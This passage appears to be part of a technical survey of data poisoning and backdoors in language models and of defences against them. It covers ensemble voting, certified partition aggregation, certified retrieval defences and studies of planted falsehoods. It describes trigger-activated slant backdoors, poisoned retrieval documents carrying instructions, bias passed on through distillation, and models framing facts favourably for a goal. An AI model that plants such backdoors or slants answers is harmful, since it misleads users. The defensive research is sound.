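When all three agreed, they would be wrong about once in 6,600 cases. At the other extreme, if all three always made the same errors, they would agree on every question and be wrong 10% of the time.

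Real models' errors are far from independent. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, against a third by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

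Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answers more often. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

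*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test on a narrower subject, found even more agreement on wrong answers. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because an operator needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

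Sometimes nearly all models make the same error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large benchmark that all 37 tested models answered wrongly. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 did. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that all gave the right answer would then appear to share an error.

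None of these studies involved planted falsehoods. How useful agreement between models is for detecting those depends on where the attacker planted them. If someone edits one model's weights or poisons one hospital's fine-tuning data, models from other developers should still give the true answer, so comparing them is a good check. But a falsehood in ordinary web text can reach many models at once. Models given the same poisoned document in their prompts may also agree on its false claim, so an operator should ask some of them without the document.

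The operator can also choose a model whose training data ended before the false text appeared. Such a model cannot have learned that text, but it will also lack information about real recent events. Voting can offer a provable guarantee only when something limits how many voters an attacker can influence.

Correlated errors also affect language models that act as judges. Kim and colleagues had accurate models grade less accurate ones and found that the judges systematically overrated the weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

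### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When a developer updates a model, the previous version can serve as a reference because the new training text did not influence it. Suppose the old version has a ΔLL of +3 for a question about aspirin and stroke, which makes the true answer about 20 times as likely as the false one. If the new version has a ΔLL of −2, the comparison shows that the update reversed the model's preference, even if the new version gives the false answer in every sample.

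Sutradhar and Roger's findings support such a comparison. When they had the original model process false answers that a trained model had written, the original model's activations showed the signs of falsehood. A developer could likewise run the old version on the new version's answers, which would cover the subjects users ask about instead of a fixed list of facts. The old version would also make a good reference model for CleanGen's comparison of token probabilities.

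Churina and colleagues showed that a clean version of a poisoned model can help locate the damage. They used activation patching, which meant replacing the poisoned model's activations at one layer with the clean model's and letting the computation continue. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of the cases where poisoning had reversed it, mostly when they replaced activations in late layers. Patching worked less well for strongly reversed beliefs, so a developer would have a better chance of finding and undoing the damage early.

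If the developer trains a new truth probe after each update, a change in the probe's output could come from the probe instead of the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends applying one frozen probe to all conditions and reporting its results alongside those of the newly trained probes. If the frozen probe's output flips for a few facts but the probe still works on the others, poisoning is a plausible explanation. If the probe fails on everything, the update may only have changed how the model represents text.

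As with CleanGen, a difference does not show which model is right, so the comparison will flag corrections along with any planted falsehoods. Someone still has to check the changed answers against evidence, but this is less work than checking every answer.

The comparison also depends on the earlier version being clean. Both versions would have learned a falsehood that entered during the first pretraining, so comparing them can expose only poison added later, such as in a recent update or in a hospital's own fine-tuning, where the hospital still has the original model. A deployer who uses a model through an API can compare the versions' answers only while the provider keeps the old one available.

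## Voting among models or documents kept apart

A developer can limit an attacker's influence by splitting the training data into disjoint parts, called shards, training one model on each, and having the models vote on every answer. A poisoned example can then corrupt only the model trained on its shard. This limit holds even if the example is fluent and nobody finds it.

### Counting the votes

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee of this kind for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Suppose 21 models vote on whether aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, and 15 answer "no" while 6 answer "yes". At worst, one changed training example makes one model switch from "no" to "yes", which shrinks the lead by two votes. If V1 is the winner's count and V2 the runner-up's, the answer is safe against k changed examples when

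V1 − V2 ≥ 2k + 1

Here 15 − 6 = 9 = 2 × 4 + 1, so k is 4. Four changes could narrow the vote to 11 against 10, and a fifth could reverse it.

The vote can include models trained on poisoned examples. If an attacker added no more than four examples, the vote gives the same answer as it would have without them. Removing an example also counts as one change toward this limit, and rewriting one counts as two because the new version may be assigned to a different shard.

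Adding an example must not move the others to different shards. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes the usual method, in which a hash function computes the shard number from the example's content. If the software instead assigned examples to shards in order, one insertion could move all the later ones and change every model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers behaviour activated by a trigger, provided the attack needs poisoned training data.

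Since k is always less than half the number of shards, a developer who wants more protection needs more shards, and each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs that are harder to learn from a few examples. According to the lethal dose conjecture, this trade-off is unavoidable. If a correct prediction needs n clean examples, the conjecture implies that a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Rare facts are therefore hard to protect this way. If 40 documents mention a disease and the developer makes 500 shards, at least 460 of the models will learn nothing about it from their shards.

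### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method from labels to text. Text is harder because each token affects all the later ones, so a guarantee for the tenth token is worthless if an attacker can change the third. There are also far too many possible answers to treat each as a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, and two models that agree on the facts will rarely write the same one.

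An answer is called stable if changing up to k training examples cannot alter any of its tokens. It is called valid if such changes cannot make the models produce a particular harmful phrase, which someone has to name in advance.

In their example, a user asks how to clean a surface. The safe answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water. The harmful one begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases toxic gas. Under stability, changing "You" to "To" is a failure, even though many safe answers begin with "To". Validity allows that change and rules out the dangerous instruction, so it is closer to what matters to the user. Validity is still a property of tokens, because the harmful phrase is an exact sequence of them. Stability is more useful when every detail counts, as in a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 grams of a chemical.

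### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Ghitu and Wicker certify validity with Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), an algorithm that computes the fewest votes an attacker would have to move to make a specific token win. The attacker moves the fewest votes by taking them from the leading token and giving them to the target. Once the leader is level with the runner-up, the attacker has to take votes from both, then from the top three, and so on.

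Suppose 21 models vote on the first word of an answer about aspirin and hemorrhagic stroke, and the operator wants to rule out "Yes".

| Votes moved in total | "No" | "Aspirin" | "It" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 |

Five changes produce a three-way tie, and a sixth makes "Yes" the winner. So the vote is valid against five changes if the tie-breaking rule puts "Yes" last, and against four otherwise. But it is not stable against even one change, because a single switch from "No" to "Aspirin" changes the first word.

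The paper's formula seems to contain an error. It returns the target's vote total at the tie instead of the number of votes moved, which overstates the protection when the target starts with several votes. If the target had eight votes and the only rival had ten, two changes would be enough, but the formula gives a much higher number. A later formula in the paper subtracts the starting votes, so the error may be only in the printed version.

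For a longer phrase, the software gives every model the prompt followed by the phrase's tokens so far, counts the votes for the next token, and repeats this until the phrase ends. Ghitu and Wicker take the smallest result for any token as the guarantee for the whole phrase. This is cautious, because an attacker needs every token to win its vote, including the hardest one.

The models can also vote on phrases of, say, five tokens. This saves computation when certifying validity, but the vote splits when models express the same fact in different words. In tests on two models, later phrases were easier to certify than early ones because many answers had turned into standard refusals by then.

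### Certified results and their cost

The strongest results are for agents, programs that let a model call outside tools such as a payment service. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of calls to 150 tools into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid call. This is close to the maximum possible with 500 shards, so nearly all the models must have agreed. The method probably did so well because choosing among 150 tools is much like classification.

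The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the original model. Some of the ensemble's wrong choices may have had strong certificates.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel on enough processors would remove the delay but not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

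They also tested preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. They split a public dataset from Anthropic into 20 shards and used the unsafe response in each pair as the phrase to rule out. The table shows the results for OLMo-1B. The last two columns give the average number of tokens, counted from the start, that the guarantee covers.

| Changed examples | First token stable | First token valid | Stable length | Valid length |
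|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 6.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 70.2% | 99.1% | 1.4 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 45.5% | 54.8% | 0.5 | 9.2 |

Validity holds against many more changed examples than stability does, but nine examples are very few in a dataset of well over 100,000 pairs. Certifying prompts in batches raises the share of prompts with a valid first token at nine changes to between 93% and 99%, depending on the model. This method assumes that the attacker wants to affect many prompts with the same poisoned shards. An attacker who cares only about the answer on aspirin and stroke can choose the shards for that one question, so the lower figures for prompts certified individually apply.

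In a separate test, the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger made the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. In the three settings where the attack worked best on a single model, it raised the rate of such mentions by 40 to 49 percentage points. With the ensemble, the increase was below 6 points in every setting.

This experimental result comes with no guarantee, since poisoning 10% of the data almost certainly puts poison in all 20 shards. Voting may not explain the whole improvement, because each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less time to learn the trigger. Testing one model trained for 250 steps on one shard would separate the two effects.

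### Retrieved documents as voters

An operator can apply the same idea to retrieval by having a model answer from each document separately, so that a poisoned document can corrupt only the answer based on it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called RobustRAG.

For multiple-choice questions, the model answers from each document separately, and the most common answer wins. Suppose the search returns ten documents and an attacker can plant k′ of them, displacing the lowest-ranked ones. The researchers count the votes from the remaining 10 − k′ documents. If the winner leads by more than k′ votes, the planted documents cannot change the result. The lead does not have to exceed 2k′ because the count already leaves out the displaced documents.

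Free-text answers need another step, because a simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and asks the model to answer again using only the frequent keywords. In the settings for short questions, a keyword has to appear in at least 20% of the answers, or in three if that is fewer, not counting answers of "I don't know". With ten answers the threshold is two, so RobustRAG drops "Fuji" if it comes from a single poisoned document. If only five documents yield an answer, the threshold falls to one and "Fuji" is kept.

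Another version has the model read each document separately, then adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. No document can add more than 1 to a token's total. This preserves more detail in long answers, but the operator needs access to the probabilities.

To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues work out every keyword list that an attacker could produce and check the model's answer to each. With one planted document among ten, 69% to 71% of multiple-choice answers were certain to be correct whatever that document contained, compared with 26% to 38% of short free-text answers. The calculation requires the correct answer and a set of clean documents, so it can measure the defence on a benchmark but cannot guarantee an answer to a new question.

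Actual attacks succeeded less often than the guarantees allow. None succeeded on more than 15% of questions, though some had succeeded on over 90% without the defence. No answer could be certified when half the documents were poisoned. Half the passages were also poisoned in the tests where ADMIT defeated voting by passage. Even a minority of poisoned documents can win the vote if most of the honest ones do not address the question.

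### Newer ways to combine documents

Keywords lose much of what a document contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. It has a model answer from each document separately, uses a second model to check the answers for contradictions, and selects the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one that the search engine ranked higher. It then gives the whole group to the first model to read together.

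This helped most with long answers. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies and another model graded them from 0 to 100. The method scored 80 without an attack and 78 or 79 when one of the ten documents was malicious. RobustRAG scored about 61 in each case. These malicious documents contained instructions to the model, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

Their guarantee allows at most a fifth of the documents to be poisoned and depends on how well the contradiction detector works. If eight of ten documents are honest, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction in no more than about 6% of the pairs of honest documents, and this limit gets stricter as the number of documents grows. Their detector is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet this condition. The theorem also applies only when the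 number of documents is "large enough", and ten may not be.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines embeddings instead of answers. It forms many small subsets of the retrieved texts, looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets, and gives the model a weighted average from the subset at the cluster's centre. More than half of the subsets must be clean. With ten texts, two of them poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but with three poisoned only 21 are, so the condition fails. On the MS-MARCO questions with 20% of the texts poisoned, the researchers report an attack success rate of 1% and an accuracy of 71%.

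The proof bounds how far poisoned texts can move the average embedding, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will keep its meaning. A statement and its denial often have similar embeddings, so a small shift could still reverse the answer's meaning.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs each document with the question through a separate open model and measures how the document changes that model's activations. It removes the part of the change that all the documents share, then discards documents whose remaining change is far from the majority's. The table shows its results for Llama-3.1-8B when PoisonedRAG planted one of the ten documents.

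| Questions | Measure | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Accuracy without attack | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Natural Questions | Attack success | 38% | 6% | 3% |
| HotpotQA | Accuracy without attack | 76% | 55% | 61% |
| HotpotQA | Attack success | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| MS-MARCO | Accuracy without attack | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| MS-MARCO | Attack success | 32% | 6% | 5% |

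Both defences reduce accuracy. RobustRAG loses the most accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, because a model that reads one document at a time cannot combine them. RAGSentinel is faster than RobustRAG, taking about 1 second per question on Natural Questions compared with 3.2 seconds. With no defence, each question takes 0.5 seconds.

RAGSentinel's proof assumes that clean documents outnumber poisoned ones and that the two kinds produce clearly different activations. A user would mainly want proof of the second assumption, which Quan and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for every false document. In their tests with another model, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time with up to two planted documents, but false answers outnumbered correct ones once four or five of the ten documents were planted.

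### What the guarantees leave out

Like a pattern list, TPA protects only against phrases that someone has named, so an attacker can get through with any version the operator overlooked. Each paraphrase needs its own calculation. The same phrase also needs a new calculation if it appears later in an answer, because the calculation assumes particular words before it.

An operator could avoid much of this by voting on meanings. Software could sort each model's answer by whether it affirms or denies that aspirin treats hemorrhagic stroke, and the vote would then be between two labels, as in the original method. The gap between RobustRAG's certified scores for multiple-choice and free-text questions suggests that voting on labels would give stronger guarantees. But the operator would still have to choose the claim to vote on, and the guarantee would depend on the software sorting the answers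 correctly.

The number of poisoned examples must also stay within k, and that number cannot be determined from the votes. Souly and colleagues planted a behaviour with 250 documents, and a guarantee against that many would require at least 501 shards, even if all their models agreed. An attacker who posts comments automatically could plant more. Slightly different copies of one false article count separately, since the hash function can send them to different shards. A developer could assign all the text from one website or author to the same shard, so that k counted sources instead of documents. An attacker with many accounts would still control many sources.

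In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker shard only the data for fine-tuning or preference training. All the models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, so every voter starts with any falsehood that model learned from web text. Sharding the pretraining data as well would require training hundreds of models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text. These models would share fewer errors than copies of one model, though even independently built models often make the same mistakes.

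None of the proofs shows that the winning answer is true. If a medical myth is common on honest websites, most shards will contain it and most retrieved documents may repeat it. The myth then wins by a wide margin and gets a strong certificate, while a recent correction that appears in only a few documents loses the vote.

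## Misleading answers that contain few false claims

A misleading answer can pass a knowledge-graph check, a search for evidence and a vote among models. For example, the reply about aspirin and hemorrhagic stroke contained only statements that are true of many ischemic strokes, so a verifier that scores claims one by one would probably accept it. The dangerous conclusion does not appear in the text, so the verifier cannot extract and reject it.

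*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the gap as one between semantics (whether the evidence supports a claim) and pragmatics (what a reader infers from the claim). Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose what they imply together, even if each claim is true.

Language models also draw wrong conclusions from true text. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six open models context that was true but did not apply to the question (advice on ischemic stroke, for example, does not apply to hemorrhagic stroke). The models often gave wrong answers to questions they otherwise answered correctly, even when they recognised in a separate test that the context did not apply. False context misled them more. Adding the correct context nearly removed the effect of the true but irrelevant text, though not the effect of the false text. A retrieval filter that removes only false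 documents would therefore miss some misleading ones.

### A story that outlasts its number

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people, including some who received only cautions. They had charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts turned this into more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a small open model on the posts to find out what it would repeat. (The main text calls the model Qwen3.5, but the appendix describes Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.)

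For comparison, they trained the same model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral background text. The false passages made up 1.76% of 256,000 training tokens. For each kind of training, they produced three models with different random seeds, and each model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings. No request contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after corrected training. Two people labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed on every one. For the models trained on the false posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers per training run.

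Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. A check that searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts and would also have flagged accurate reports of the 183 people facing legal action.

These answers do contain a false claim, so a verifier with the police report could reject a sentence about 13 arson arrests. It might be less likely to reject an answer that gives the correct number of people, 24, but says they were arrested for arson. A lenient verifier could treat that as a loose paraphrase of "charged over alleged deliberately lit fires".

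Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording independently. They wrote passages that put the number of people at either 24 or 183 and described either charges or arson arrests. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four questions, so each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
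|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The arrest wording produced the arrest story whether the number was right or wrong, and the wrong number alone did not produce it. A second set of 36 answers per combination was similar, with 14 and 16 arrest claims after the arrest wording and none after the charges wording. The samples are small and the arrest wording also changed the length of the passages, but the difference appeared in all three training runs.

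Models trained on accurate text can still give inaccurate answers. After training on the corrected posts, 18 of 36 answers gave a wrong number of charges, compared with 17 after the false posts and 2 after neutral text. The models learned from the corrections that the case was about charges, but not how many there were.

In a further test, the researchers asked the models how many people police had charged and applied a fixed rule to each reply, such as whether the number exceeded 50 or 100. The models trained on the false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 at the final one. Most of the replies that changed became 133, which is also above both limits, and wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. The posts can't explain all of these errors, because the models made 68 wrong decisions after neutral training and 48 after corrected training.

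### From a planted fact to a decision

To measure how a false fact affects a decision, Tian and Rizoiu built a game called Guess the Capital. Each board has eight cards naming cities, including a country's true capital and a false one that the researchers planted in training. The model answers seven true-or-false questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, so a different pick on the same board can come only from different answers.

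Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the rule can correct one wrong answer. The planted capital can beat the true one only if at least three of the four answers that separate them match the planted capital, or if two do and the tie-break selects it.

The training text contained 1,000 statements per chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A control model was trained on true statements in the same positions, with the same templates, schedule and random seed. This control was needed because extra training can damage a model even when all the training text is true. In one test with a different decision task, a truthfully trained Llama model answered all 12 direct questions about capitals correctly but gave no valid reply to any of 768 decision prompts.

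The researchers tested eight open models, with five training runs each. In the direct test, they compared the probabilities of the true capital and the planted one as completions of a sentence. The table shows five of the eight models.

| Model | Planted capital preferred when asked directly | Planted card picked, true training | Planted card picked, false training | True card picked, true training | True card picked, false training |
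|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

In the direct test, all eight models favoured the planted capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, but false training raised its share of picks in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. An auditor who relied on the direct test would have greatly overestimated how often the models acted on the planted fact.

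The rule's error correction accounts for part of the gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the planted side 42.4% of the time. If its four separating answers were independent, at least three would favour the planted capital on

4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21

or 21% of boards, which is close to the observed 21.3%. Most of the drop from 100% thus occurred before the rule combined the answers. The model always preferred the false capital when completing a sentence, but often didn't use it when asked whether the capital was on a list. A decision that depended on one such answer would have been easier to corrupt than the game.

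Counting only how often the attacker's planted capital is picked also understates the harm. False training lowered the share of correct picks by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. The largest drop was in Gemma-2-9B, whose picks of the planted capital rose by only 10.3 points. Some answers fitted the true capital and others the planted one, and such a mixture can point to a third city.

### Facts that pass the direct test

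Direct questions can also miss an effect. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so an audit using direct questions would have passed those facts. Those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's pick changed from the true capital to the planted one, and 12 of 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Between two truthfully trained models, about three boards changed this way at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

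For the smaller model, the true capital's lead on these facts had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. A pass-or-fail test would pass both, so an auditor should record the size of the lead as well as its direction. A probability test can also pass a fact that the model then states wrongly. In a separate study, Llama-3.1-8B named the planted capital in 17 answers, and the true capital had the higher score in ten of them.

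Asking a poisoned model for another fact first can also change its answer. One such model correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it answered "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Only four prompts met all the researchers' conditions for this test, so it shows that the error can happen but not how common it is.

These results are a reason for auditors to test summaries, briefings and decisions as well as direct answers. Tests of decisions also need a control, because otherwise an auditor may blame poison for damage that ordinary training caused. A developer can pay to train a matched clean model as the control. A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't, and if it compared the model with an earlier version, it couldn't separate the effects of the poison from those of the other training.

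### What truthful retraining repaired

Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair poisoned models by training them further, but leaving out the false statements was not enough. In one study, after 2,048 more steps on text that did not mention the affected countries, the number of answers that began with a planted false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

In a study where false statements had replaced the true ones, later training on the true statements restored the models' direct answers, and they preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons. But they picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

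The loss is odd because the poisoned models had scored 81% to 94% in the game before the correction. Afterwards, they picked the planted capital on only 25 of 825 boards, but their answers were nearly random. They were as likely to answer "true" when that was wrong as when it was right. The correction seems to have damaged their ability to answer this kind of question, and a direct test would have missed this.

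The result may depend on how the poison was introduced. When the researchers had added false statements alongside the true ones, correction raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8%, and game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In studies with other models or other kinds of fact, the clean controls often failed too, so those failures can't be attributed to poison.

The experiments show that a model's direct answers and its decisions can be inconsistent with each other, but the percentages may be very different for a large commercial model. The correction study used three training runs of one small model, and the largest model in the main game uses only 3 billion of its 48 billion parameters at a time. The dose was extreme for the smallest models, with false text making up about 35% of the tokens. The game is also artificial, and the bushfire study covers a single false story.

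### Models that take a side

Some attacks target the slant of an answer rather than its facts. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained models that behaved normally unless the input mentioned a chosen name. When an article contained the name, their summarising model wrote a summary with a chosen slant, such as a positive one. During training, a second model scored the slant of each output. The training favoured summaries that resembled human-written ones and had the chosen slant, but discouraged the slant when the name was absent.

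The researchers measured summary quality with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. On BBC news articles, the score fell only from 41.7 to 40.2 when the name was present, while the share of positive summaries rose from 41.2% to 65.3%. A model that continued news text produced positive text in 94.4% of cases, up from 48.3%, and its perplexity rose from 26.3 to 29.4. Translation quality dropped more, with the standard score for German to English falling from 39.4 to 32.1.

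A summary can be unfair or inaccurate even if its ROUGE score holds steady. For an article about a Scottish town, the human-written summary described huge mounds of waste from the town's old shale mines. The slanted summary described a strong sense of optimism about the town's future, and it scored 37.3, while the unslanted model's summary scored 32.1.

The attack did not always work. Some articles were too negative for a coherent positive summary, and on one large news collection the share of positive summaries rose by only 2.5 points. The slant also weakened when it passed to other models. Training a new model partly on slanted summaries raised its share of positive summaries by 12.5 points, while further training the slanted model on clean data left an increase of 3.6 points.

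To detect such a model, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put candidate names into many test articles and measured how far each name moved the embedding of the output. They flagged a name if

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

where x is the average shift for that name, M is the median shift over all names, and MAD is the median distance from M. The test needs only the model's outputs. It found the trigger, "Twitter", in three slanted models from a list of 40 company names, and the researchers did not have to tell it which slant to look for.

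The tester must have the right name on the list, and each name requires a run through all the test articles. Long lists are likely to produce false alarms. If the shifts for harmless names followed a bell curve, about 1.25% of them would exceed the limit, and a clean model tested on 40 names would have about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. An attacker can also train the model to change its output less, but this weakens the slant.

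Those models were small and each did one task. More recently, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran more than 1,000 evaluations of attacks in which whoever builds the model plants the slant. Triggers based on a topic generally produced negative slants better than triggers based on particular words, but it was difficult to produce positive ones with either. The attacks largely preserved the model's general ability. The two defences they tested, including CleanGen, reduced the slant but either removed much of the model's ability or required a lot of computation.

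Slant can also spread when one model learns from another's answers. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) planted promotions for an invented organisation called Gibble in a "teacher" model, then trained "student" models on its answers. The attack needed only 25 to 50 poisoned examples, or 0.25% to 0.5% of the teacher's training set.

### The same facts in a different light

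A deployer can slant answers without training the model, by adding an instruction to the prompt. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 models on 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should choose a health plan. Each decision came with three facts in favour and three against. The models wrote one summary as a neutral assistant and, without being told to deceive anyone, another as, for example, an enrolment specialist whose employer wanted more families to join.

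The models included 99.6% of the unfavourable facts in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in the others, so a check for missing facts would rarely have detected a difference. But the order and wording changed. Among pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the share in which the favourable fact came first rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The wording became more favourable in all 12 models. For instance, a maximum annual cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

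Giannouris and colleagues used a small model to score the wording, and its scores matched their judgement in 79 of 100 cases. Two people also compared pairs of summaries without knowing which instruction had produced each one. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time among the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and 14% of the time among the 25 with the lowest. This difference supports the measure as a rough guide, though the sample left out all the pairs with scores in between.

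DEJA's evasive answers, which bury a correct fact in invented doubts, are another case in which the presentation does most of the harm.

### Testing for slant and omission

JANUS suggests checking an answer against a balanced reference, and uses the same model's neutral summary as that reference. This reveals slant caused by the instruction, but a poisoned model might slant both texts equally, so the comparison would show no difference. Detecting slant caused by poisoning would require a reference from a clean model or a person.

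To find omissions, a tester needs a fuller source to compare the answer against. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews with the complete articles. Every preview leaves something out, so a tester also needs a rule for which omissions matter. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict on a claim. For example, "Doctors often give aspirin soon after a stroke" would pass a check on its own, but it would fail once the fact-checking software added that the user had asked about hemorrhagic stroke.

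The software first has to identify what is missing, which current models do poorly. *RCMN* (2026) found that models can often predict how readers will interpret a misleading message, but are much less reliable at identifying how it misleads, especially when it does so by leaving information out.

A simpler approach is to ask a model for a single misleadingness score. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.4 mini on claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At one cut-off, the score flagged 92% of the false or mostly false claims, but also 48% of the true or mostly true ones. That is too many accurate claims for the score to be used to block answers automatically.

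Testers could also have people read an answer and say what they would do, such as whether they would give a patient aspirin. But a persuasive answer can change a decision without being misleading. In the JANUS comparison, people judged the goal-driven summary more likely to prompt action in half of the low-distortion pairs, but more misleading in only 14%. This test therefore works best when one decision is clearly right, as in Guess the Capital.

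Human reviewers can weigh all of this together, but how often they agree depends on the question. In the bushfire study, two reviewers agreed on all 240 answers when judging whether the text asserted arson arrests, but on only 52.5% when judging whether the answer responded to the request.

### Who decides what is balanced

All these checks depend on someone's judgement of what a fair answer is. JANUS classified facts as favourable or unfavourable and supplied three of each, but real evidence is rarely divided so evenly. A summary of vaccine research that gave harms and benefits equal space would mislead most readers. On a political question, two honest reviewers may disagree about which facts an answer has to include, and whoever writes the reference can introduce their own bias.

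The objection is weaker in narrow fields with agreed standards. Drug regulators decide which warnings a medicine's leaflet must contain, and the New South Wales police report distinguishes a charge from a caution. *SoK* makes a similar point about finance, where many claims are arithmetic that VeriFin can check against filed data. But a company could still choose which correct figures to mention.

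PolitiFact's journalists also treat omission as a reason to lower a statement's rating. Their scale, as *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) describes it, gives "half true" to a partly accurate statement that leaves out important details. Someone still has to judge which details are important.

Professional norms may already affect how models write. In JANUS, most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios, which the researchers attribute to the precision and caution expected in legal writing. A hospital could make its norms explicit by requiring every answer about aspirin and stroke to name the type of stroke and warn about bleeding. Software or a nurse could then check each answer for both. No comparable list of requirements exists for a news summary about a politician or a company, the kind of subject for which Bagdasaryan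 and Shmatikov designed their attack.
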